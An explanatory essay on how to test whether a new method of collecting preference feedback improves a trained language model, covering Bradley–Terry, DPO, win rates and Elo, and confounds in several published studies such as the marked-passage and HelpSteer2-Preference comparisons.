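# How to show that a new way of collecting feedback improves the trained model

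## How feedback becomes a trained model and a win rate

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. That makes it fluent but not especially useful, so in post-training, developers train it toward answers people want. Much of post-training uses feedback. People or other language models judge the model's outputs, and developers train the model on those judgements. These techniques are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

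A feedback method is the procedure behind those judgements: who judges, what they see, what question they answer and how the developer records the answer. Developers often change it, for example by asking for ratings instead of choices or by letting a model do the labelling, and then report that a model trained on the new data wins more comparisons than one trained on the old. Better feedback may well explain the gain, but other steps between an annotator's click and the win rate could also produce it. The easiest way to see how is to follow a single prompt through the whole process.

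### One prompt, two responses, one judgement

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a delayed assignment. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Suppose the developer generates two. One suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new date, and drafts it. The other tells the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. An annotator reads both and picks the first. The developer stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected responses as a preference pair.

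Most real judgements are harder than this. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. The answers were written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. A plain choice between two answers took 419 seconds on average. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

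The annotator could also have rated each response alone, say from one to five, but ratings are still usually converted to pairs. For its DPO runs (DPO is a training method explained below), *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) marks responses with an average rating of five as positive and responses at least two points lower as negative, then forms every positive–negative pair for the prompt. A prompt with two fives and three twos therefore yields six pairs, and a prompt where every response got a four yields none. Graded comparisons also lose information before training. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but that nearly everyone reduces such answers to chosen and rejected. Training then treats a slight preference the same as a strong one.

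### From pairs to a training signal

The step from votes to numbers rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of the vote:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $r$ is the score, or reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the polite reply scores 2 and the curt one scores 1, the polite reply should win $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, of votes. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same percentage, because only the difference between the scores matters.

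In classic RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model to the pairs. This is a network that outputs a score $r(x,y)$, trained to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the second round of RLHF has a known best solution: the ideal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turn that around and the reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so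 the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that involves nothing but the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log\rho(y_w) - \log\rho(y_l))\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winning and losing responses. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference copy. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 when training has made a response more likely and below 1 when less likely. $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Logarithms are natural.

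In the example of the student's email, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair starts at $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$, because the model and its reference are identical at first and both ratios are 1. If training then doubles the probability of the polite reply and halves that of the curt one, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log 0.5) = 0.139$ and the loss falls to 0.626. If the annotator had preferred the curt reply, the same shift would have raised the loss to 0.765, and training would have pushed the probabilities in the opposite direction.

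In that formula, the vote only decides which response is $y_w$. The prompt, the two responses, the number of pairs in $\mathcal{D}$, the reference model and $\beta$ are set separately, and they also affect the trained model, as do settings outside the formula. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* reports that the choice between two learning rates (the size of each training step) changed the win rate against a version of GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, as large as many of the gains that developers credit to better feedback.

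### Win rate and Elo

To test the result, the developer takes fresh prompts, lets the trained model and an opponent answer each one, and asks a judge which answer is better. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model. Win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model wins, with a tie usually counting as half. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write it as an expectation:

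$$\text{Win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_0$ the opponent. A win rate is thus always relative to a set of prompts, an opponent and a judge, and a judge can have tastes that happen to suit one of the methods under test.

With more than two models, separate win rates become unwieldy, and developers often report Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model $i$ gets a rating $R_i$, and the expected win rate of model $i$ against model $j$ is

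$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a gap of 400 means 91%. Chess federations update ratings after every game because players improve and decline, whereas a frozen model stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that its public leaderboard would replace running updates with a Bradley–Terry model. LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, still uses Bradley–Terry to rank models.

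In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the best model trained on marked passages had a rating of 1634 from human judges, and the model trained on ordinary A/B choices had 1465. The 169-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 73%. But their 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to win rates from 51% to 81%. The ratings for all seven models are based on 263 human comparisons.

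An Elo figure is also a prediction from a fitted curve, so it depends on that curve's assumptions. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if model A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real judges may prefer A to C more or less often than that.

### What a developer can change

Zhang and Ranganath split preference data into four parts: the prompts, the source of the first response, the source of the second, and the label. A new feedback method often changes several of these at once, not just the label. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *AIR* that improvements attributed to better annotation may come from more varied prompts or better responses.

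Some changes, such as a new question format, can leave the prompts and response pairs as they were. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. Adding this question increased labelling time by roughly 6–10%. A dollar amount does not fit the DPO loss, so the paper used a squared-error loss for the new arm. That arm's higher win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark (5.9% against 3.8%) is therefore the result of changing both the question and the loss.

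A developer can also give annotators different tools or guidelines. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without language-model tools matched a trusted set of labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. People who could use a model to check facts matched the labels more often. More guidance does not always help. When He and colleagues used a language model as the annotator, adding a fine-grained checklist to its instructions lowered the trained model's average benchmark score from 41.2 to 40.3. They kept the prompts and the number of pairs the same, but each prompt had four scored responses, so new scoring instructions could still change which two were paired.

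The developer can also have a model label the data instead of people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares human labels with labels from a very small model, OPT-125M, as training data for a model a hundred times larger. Under DPO, training on the small model's labels gave a slightly higher average win rate than training on human labels, 54.0% against 53.1%. Under IPO, another training loss, it gave a much lower one, 49.0% against 55.1%. Because the result depends on the training loss, it is hard to say which labels are better overall.

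Other changes also alter the rest of the data. Switching to chatbot users as annotators, for example, changes the prompts, the responses and the number of pairs. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes using the clicks of ordinary users who see two answers side by side. The prompts are then whatever those users type. The two answers deliberately come from different models so that the developer can spot careless users and discard their votes. Attentive users should favour the stronger model, while users who click at random will split evenly.

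More detailed feedback can have much the same effect. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators marked the passages they disliked, an average of 4.7 per response, and gave reasons. Llama then rewrote the response one passage at a time, and each version formed a preference pair with the one before it. This produced 1,303 pairs, compared with 277 from A/B choices. More than four-fifths of the responses in the 1,303 pairs were rewrites made after annotators gave feedback. The two arms also started from different models and used different losses.

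The last option is to choose which pairs to label. Generating responses costs much less than having people judge them, so Han, Goyal and Ma (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026) generate a larger pool of responses and send only the most informative comparisons to annotators. In one experiment, they drew eight responses for each of 175 prompts and picked one pair per prompt. In another, they picked 175 prompts out of 1,000. This keeps the number of labels fixed and leaves the annotators' task unchanged.

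| Change | Example | Prompts | Responses | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question format | Willingness to pay (Whitfill and Slocum) | Same | Same | Same, but ratings in place of choices can change it |
| Tools and guidelines | Fact-checking with a model (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | Can stay the same | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
| Human or AI labels | Labels from a small model (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*) | Can stay the same | Can stay the same | Can stay the same |
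| Annotators | Ordinary users (Cai and Li) | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Detail | Marked passages and rewrites (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Same | Changed | Changed |
| Choice of pairs | Most informative pairs (Han and colleagues) | Changed in one version | Changed | Same |

### Three meanings of "does it improve the model?"

Someone who asks whether a new feedback method improves the model may want to know any of three things.

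The label-only effect is the change in the trained model when the labels differ but the prompts, responses, amount of data and training stay the same. It isolates what the annotators' judgements contributed. The whole-method effect is the change when one method replaces another with everything that comes with it, including extra pairs and rewritten responses. The 169 Elo points for marked passages are an estimate of this effect. The effect per dollar is the change when both methods get the same budget and each uses it in its own way, so a slower or more expensive method produces less data.

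These effects can differ in sign as well as size. A method with slightly worse labels but five times as many pairs could have a negative label-only effect and a positive whole-method effect. Expert annotators might make both effects positive and still yield less improvement per dollar, if the same money would have bought ten times as many ordinary judgements.

There are three views of what a fair test is, and they differ on which of these effects it should measure. Some people compare the trained models' final win rates, which measures the whole-method effect. Others insist on changing only the labels, which measures the label-only effect. A third group compares methods at equal cost, which measures the effect per dollar.

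## The case for judging by the trained model's win rate

The case for judging feedback methods by the final model is that people who use a chatbot never see its training labels, only its replies, which either help them or don't. On this view, a developer deciding whether annotators should mark passages or vote on whole answers should train a model each way and see which one people prefer. If one method also produces rewritten responses or extra pairs, the comparison should include them because they are part of what the developer is choosing.

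Checking the labels themselves, or the reward model that learns from them, takes less work than comparing final models, but it would be enough only if better labels reliably produced better models.

### Accurate labels do not guarantee a better model

Developers usually grade a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred response above the others. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that measures this accuracy, found that it is a good guide when the reward model only has to pick the best of several finished responses. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depends on the training setup.

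Some labelling errors can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, in which the model's own responses gain probability if they score above its current average. In a simplified setting with one prompt and responses that share no features, the logit $z_t(y)$ of a response (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

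$$\frac{d}{dt}z_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - V_t\big)$$

where $\pi_t(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V_t$ the model's average reward at time $t$.

Suppose a model gives a useless reply (true reward 0) 69% of the time, a passable one (0.5) 30% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The passable reply gets an upward push of $0.30 \times 0.34 = 0.102$, while the excellent one gets only $0.01 \times 0.84 = 0.0084$, about a twelfth as much, because the model rarely produces it. Training therefore pulls the model toward the passable reply, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stall near such responses for an arbitrarily long time. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the passable reply 0. The average drops to 0.01, the passable reply gets a small push down, and the excellent one gets a slightly larger push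 up than before. Training with the less accurate reward model would therefore produce a better language model, or at least improve it faster.

The proof covers a much simpler class of models than real chatbots. But when Shang and colleagues trained Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, ranking accuracy was also an imperfect predictor of the trained model's performance. Versions of ranking accuracy that weighted errors by their likely harm usually tracked performance better, though sometimes still weakly.

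Zhang and Ranganath ran an experiment that removed labelling error. For each of two public preference datasets, they trained a judge model, relabelled the data with it, and used the same judge to measure win rates. Some of their models learned from a reward model fitted to those labels. Others learned directly from the judge, so their training signal matched the test exactly. With the objective closest to standard RLHF, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the models trained with the fitted reward model won 55% to 70% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on the strength of regularization. The models trained directly with the judge won 42% to 55%. With a different objective on the other dataset, training directly with the judge did better at three of four settings. Across all the runs, the training loss predicted the win rate well ($p < 0.001$), but the source of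 the preference signal did not predict it ($p = 0.97$).

This is a good argument for testing the model instead of the labels. It also makes a win rate harder to interpret, because if the result depends this much on how well the optimization worked, a gap between two arms may be mostly due to optimization rather than feedback.

### Why win rate and not some other score

Zhang and Ranganath also argue, more ambitiously, that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. They consider an evaluation $\phi$ that takes a model $\pi$, an opponent $\pi_0$ (the "anchor") and a "query-preference environment", and returns a number. The environment consists of the prompts and the probability $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ that the judge prefers response $y$ to response $y_0$ for prompt $x$. They require $\phi$ to meet two conditions.

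They call one condition preference-consistency. In the simplest case, with one prompt $x$, a model that always answers $y$ and an anchor that always answers $y_0$, the score must be $h(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x))$ for some strictly increasing function $h$. This means the model must score higher when the judge is more likely to prefer its response to the anchor's.

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, concerns mixtures. If a model behaves like $\pi_1$ with probability $a$ and like $\pi_2$ the rest of the time, its score must be

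$$\phi(\pi) = a\,\phi(\pi_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(\pi_2)$$

and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors. Each response then counts in proportion to how often the model actually gives it.

Together the conditions leave only one form:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is because any model is a mixture of models that each always give one response. Prevalence-consistency makes the mixture's score the weighted average of their scores, and preference-consistency determines each of those scores. Suppose a model answers the student politely 80% of the time and curtly 20% of the time, and the judge prefers the polite reply to the anchor's with probability 0.7 and the curt one with probability 0.3. With $h(p) = p$, the model's score must be $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$, which is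 the ordinary win rate.

Several common measures don't reliably show whether the trained model writes better responses. Ranking accuracy on a stored dataset weights each pair by how often it occurs there, even if the model would almost never write those responses. Training can also lower the DPO loss by ranking the stored pairs better while making bad responses outside the dataset more likely. For this reason, Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to choose between saved versions of a DPO model by win rate rather than loss.

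### What the argument assumes

The conditions are sensible, but prevalence-consistency, for example, rules out any credit for variety, because each response is scored independently of what else the model might have written. The theorem also concerns only what one can conclude from preference data. A developer who can check answers for factual errors, or who worries about harms that judges overlook, has good reason to use other measures as well.

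The theorem also doesn't pick out a single score, and different choices of $h$ can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of beating the anchor on every prompt, while model B has a 95% chance on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% to 57.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, B scores higher, 0.78 to 0.41, because log-odds rise steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Zhang and Ranganath show that under Bradley–Terry the same model is the best possible for every $h$ and every anchor, but that doesn't determine which of two imperfect models is better.

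The choice of anchor also matters in practice. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They compared the resulting rankings with a human ranking from LMArena, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, tau was 0.58 when Qwen3 32B was the anchor and 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 was a poor anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. They found that the choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. They recommend comparing models directly when there are only two or three, as is usual when testing a new feedback method.

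For feedback methods, the most important assumption concerns the environment. Zhang and Ranganath define the preference probabilities by whatever setting the user chooses for collecting preferences. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), which also avoids assuming hidden quality scores, treats those probabilities as the basic object that comparison data encode. But a new feedback method may change those probabilities. Annotators with fact-checking tools will prefer different answers from annotators without them, and each group may prefer the model trained on its own labels. The theorem then supports both win rates and gives no reason to trust one over the other, so a developer has to choose a judge and defend that choice on other grounds.

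So the theorem only partly supports the win-rate view. It shows that a developer who has settled on prompts, an opponent and a judge should score the trained model by some form of win rate, but not that a higher win rate came from better feedback.

### Marked passages against A/B choices

The December 2025 study by CH-Wang and colleagues on marked passages is a good example of what a win-rate comparison can establish. It has several arms, human judges and a detailed appendix, and the main gap it reports is large.

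The data consist of 277 annotated responses to questions GPT-4.1 wrote about Yelp reviews (86), news articles (81), Wikipedia pages (67) and research papers on AI (43). In a pilot, three annotators marked passages in 100 responses and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers turned these explanations into a checklist of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then read responses two at a time, marked passages in both, ticked reasons and chose the better response. They marked 145 passages they liked and 1,303 they disliked. The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, only 9% longer than a plain A/B choice.

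Different annotators almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues do not see this as disagreement, because annotators were not asked to mark every fault and might well accept each other's marks as reasonable.

When Llama rewrote the responses, a program compared successive versions and discarded any chain of edits in which a step changed more than one passage. Nobody checked whether each new version was better than the last, although the training data were built on the assumption that it was.

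If annotators read responses in pairs and made one choice per pair, 277 annotated responses would seem to give about 139 A/B choices. However, the paper lists 277 pairs for the A/B arm and does not explain the difference.

CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven models, all descended from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Model | Preference pairs | Starting point | Loss | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
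|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | None | – | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Supervised model, trained to imitate the final rewrites | None | Original | Supervised | 1377 | 1353 |
| A/B choices | 277 | Original | DPO | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | Supervised model | APO-down | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final rewrite | 277 | Supervised model | APO-down | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single edits, cut to 277 | 277 | Supervised model | APO-down | 1620 | 1602 |
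| Single edits, all | 1,303 | Supervised model | APO-down | 1634 | 1629 |

APO-down is a loss related to DPO and designed for pairs of very similar responses. The researchers tried four losses for every kind of pair and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

For the human test, four people made 263 comparisons of responses to 40 new prompts. The paper does not say whether they were the same four who had annotated the training data. Seven models make 21 pairings, so each pairing got only about 12.5 comparisons on average. The best arm led the A/B arm by 169 points, or a win rate of about 73%, but with so few comparisons its true advantage could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

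The 73% is also a prediction from the fitted ratings, since the paper doesn't report how often the best arm beat the A/B arm head to head. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena and found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than Bradley–Terry ratings predict, probably because people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling in 64.7% of decisive votes, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. All seven models in the text-span study are siblings, some closer than others, so the true head-to-head rate could plausibly be several points above or below 73%.

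The model-judged test used a GPT-4 evaluator to compare all 21 pairings on each of 138 prompts, for a total of 2,898 comparisons. In this test, the best arm led the A/B arm by 253 points (interval 207 to 291), which is a win rate of about 81% (77% to 84%). This estimate is far more precise, provided one trusts the evaluator's judgments.

Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. CH-Wang and colleagues computed them by redrawing the prompts 1,000 times and refitting the ratings, without retraining the models. The appendix lists the batch size, learning rates and other settings, but not the number of training runs or random seeds. Each arm is probably a single run, so a second run could change the gap by an unknown amount.

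Even so, human judges and the GPT-4 evaluator both put the whole method well ahead of A/B choices, and it took 9% more annotation time. A developer choosing between the two procedures for a similar model and similar questions would have reason to pick marked passages, though the size of the gain would probably change if the comparison were repeated.

### Where the gain could have come from

The cause of the gain is much less clear. The number of pairs explains little of it. When the researchers cut the single edits from 1,303 pairs to 277, the same number as in the A/B arm, the human rating fell only from 1634 to 1620. That leaves 155 of the 169 points, or a win rate of about 71% over the A/B arm. The interval for the 14-point drop is wide, from a loss of 120 points to a gain of 105, but the model judge's rating also fell only slightly, by 27 points.

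The supervised step is a less obvious case. Every arm with edits started from a model that had already learned to imitate the final rewrites, and the A/B arm did not. This step did not visibly improve the model on its own, as the supervised model scored 1377 and the original Llama scored 1383. But it could still have made the later preference training more effective. Giving the A/B arm its own supervised step, using the responses annotators preferred, would have avoided this question.

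The difference in losses is easier to defend. DPO sometimes broke down completely on the single edits, so using one loss for every arm would have put some of them at a disadvantage. Letting each arm use the loss that suits it makes sense when comparing whole methods, but it complicates a comparison of labels because the loss changes too.

The rewritten responses are probably the most serious confound. In the A/B arm, the preferred response is at best the better of two that Llama happened to generate. In the other arms, it is a response that Llama has revised with an annotator's notes in hand. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a reason to expect this to matter a great deal. They show that if preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

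$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and only $\pi_w$ remains. The trained model then reproduces the preferred responses, so it is as good as they are. In experiments, Pan and colleagues found that the trained model improved steadily as the preferred responses got better, but changed little when the rejected ones got better or worse.

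The formula doesn't describe the text-span study exactly, because an edited response depends heavily on the original, and the arms with edits used $\beta = 0.1$ and a different loss. Still, the ratings fit the general idea. Three of the arms had the same annotators, number of pairs, supervised start and loss. The human rating was 1525 when the preferred response had only its first fault fixed, 1612 when it was the final rewrite, and 1620 when the pairs were single edits from anywhere in the chain. The pairs in that last arm also differed by one edit, but their preferred responses had usually already been through earlier fixes. More varied edits could also explain its higher rating. The human test is too small to separate these arms reliably, but the model judge put the first-edit arm at least 147 points behind the best one.

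All of this concerns the rewriting, and the study has no arm that shows how much the annotators contributed to it. Llama might have improved its responses without any notes. At every step, it was also instructed to check for formatting errors and fix them, whatever the annotator had marked. CH-Wang and colleagues mention that a language model could supply the feedback itself, but did not try it. An arm in which Llama revised the same responses the same number of times without notes, or with notes written about a different response, would have measured what the annotators added. Without one, the 169 points could be due mostly to the annotators' marks or mostly to a model editing its own work.

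## The case for changing only the labels

The surest way to rule out other explanations for a gain is to change only the labels. On this view, a gain can be attributed to the labelling only if every arm of the comparison has the same prompts, responses, number of pairs, training and amount of tuning. If the trained models still differ by more than chance, the labels are the only remaining explanation.

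The explanation for a gain matters for what a developer does next, though one who just needs a better model this month may not care about it. If annotators' judgement produced the gain, it makes sense to hire more annotators or train them better. If a model produced it by rewriting its own answers, the developer can get most of it with only some computing. The explanation also affects whether the gain will carry over to another model, whose responses will have different faults.

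### What has to stay the same

The DPO loss shows exactly what separates two arms when only the labels differ. Suppose an old method and a new one label the same $N$ pairs. For pair $i$, let $u_i$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss when the old method's choice counts as the winner. Where the methods agree, the pair adds $-\log\sigma(u_i)$ to both losses. Where they disagree, it adds $-\log\sigma(-u_i)$ to the new one. Since $\sigma(u)/\sigma(-u) = e^{u}$, the difference between the two losses for any given model is

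$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D} u_i$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs on which the methods disagree. In the example of the student's email, reversing the vote raised the loss from 0.626 to 0.765, and the difference of 0.139 is the value of $u$ for that pair.

If two methods agree on 80% of 1,000 pairs, the two models are trained on different labels for only 200 pairs. The effect of changing only the labels will therefore often be small, and detecting it can take a lot of data.

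Tuning is harder to match than data. A learning rate that suits one kind of label may be wrong for another, so it is better to give every arm the same search than the same settings. Each arm then has the same candidate settings, number of runs and validation data for choosing between runs. An arm with more runs has an advantage, especially if the developer picks the best run using the test reported in the results. If equally good runs vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of three will score about 0.4 points above average by luck, and the best of ten about 0.8.

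### Ratings and choices for the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran an early matched comparison to test whether ratings or choices make better training data for a reward model. They set three conditions for the comparison to be fair.

To compare two kinds of label fairly, both must cover the same prompts and responses, and annotators must give each kind in the form that training will use. Converting ratings to choices loses information, because two responses can both deserve a 3 while one is still preferable. The labels must also be high quality, since noise can hide a real difference. Reward models built on Llama 3 70B and trained on three older datasets had not passed 60% on a set of hard chat comparisons where guessing gets 50%. Two labelling methods could easily have tied on data like that because the model learned little from either.

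The data had about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators rated each response on five scales, including helpfulness, and then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on the 2,985 pairs of responses in RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

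| Training labels | Method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Predict all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Ratings | Predict helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices | Standard Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Choices | Bradley–Terry with a required margin | 91.5 |
| Choices | Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then ratings converted to choices | Helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then choices | Helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
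| Ratings, then choices | The same, plus extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best ratings-only model scored 93.0 and the best choices-only model 92.7, which is close to a tie. But the result for choices depends heavily on the loss. The scaled version multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With the standard loss, which ignores the strength of the preference, ratings would have won by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the labels matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them. That seems right for these data, and it means that a developer who tries only the standard loss may blame the labels for a weakness in the training.

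Annotators gave both kinds of label for the same responses, but the two arms did not train on the same set, so the match is less exact than the conditions suggest. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most about the preference, and another 22% on which the average preference rounded to zero. That left 6,766 training pairs for the preference arm, while the ratings arm apparently kept the full dataset. When they put the disputed 10% back, the score of the ratings-then-choices model fell from 93.7 to 92.7, a drop more than three times the gap between the two single-label arms.

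Annotators rated the responses before choosing between them. Someone who has just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second, and the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. Annotators who had not rated the responses first might have chosen differently. The study therefore compares two records of the same annotation session. This is a good way to find out what each record contains, but the results may not hold for a developer who collects choices instead of ratings.

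The tuning was similar but not equal. Each model got the same search over three learning rates. Ratings models trained for two passes through the data and choice models for one, because a second pass made the choice models worse. Wang and colleagues then used RewardBench scores to pick between saved versions of each model, so every number in the table is somewhat inflated. The 94.1 is probably the most inflated, because they got it by pushing the model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them, and tried nearly thirty distances.

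The most convincing evidence about the labels comes from the two-stage models. Adding choices after ratings raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, but any second stage might have done that. So Wang and colleagues also ran the second stage on the original ratings converted to choices, and that model scored 92.9. Since the extra stage didn't help by itself, the annotators' choices must have added something, most likely in pairs where both responses had the same rating, because annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of those.

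They also trained a chat model with DPO on each set of labels, using the same search over settings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model to compare responses with a reference model's and corrects for length, the model trained on choices scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6. The standard error of that gap is about 2.1 points, counting only variation between test questions. On Arena-Hard the scores were 52.8 and 47.7, but the model had scored 55.7 before any of this training, so both sets of labels made it worse on that test, the choices less so. The comparison also breaks their own second condition, because it converts the ratings into a form nobody collected them for.

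Differences in training can easily outweigh effects of this size. Wang and colleagues used the same reward model and prompts to train one chat model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and another with REINFORCE, a simpler one. The PPO model scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard and the REINFORCE model scored 85.0. If a comparison of two labelling methods had used a different one of these algorithms for each, the algorithms would have determined almost all of the result.

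### Six ways of asking a model for scores

The study by He and colleagues trained a chat model in every arm, so it doesn't depend on reward-model benchmarks. The annotator was a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored four responses per prompt from 0 to 9. The researchers wrote six versions of its instructions. The simplest had it score one response at a time. The others showed two responses together and added various combinations of guidelines, explanations and a checklist of task-specific questions. In each arm, the researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 30,000 pairs, using the same settings.

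They later repeated the experiment with a different annotator model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a different prompt set, UltraFeedback. The table gives the model's average score on five benchmarks, which was 34.03 before DPO. Three of the published averages do not match the benchmark scores beside them, so the table gives recalculated averages for those, marked with an asterisk.

| Instructions to the annotator model | Main experiment | Different annotator | Different prompts |
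|---|---|---|---|
| Score one response | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Score two together | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34* |
| Two, with guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35* |
| Two, with explanations | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two, with both | 41.23 | 41.04* | 41.93 |
| Two, with both and a checklist | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

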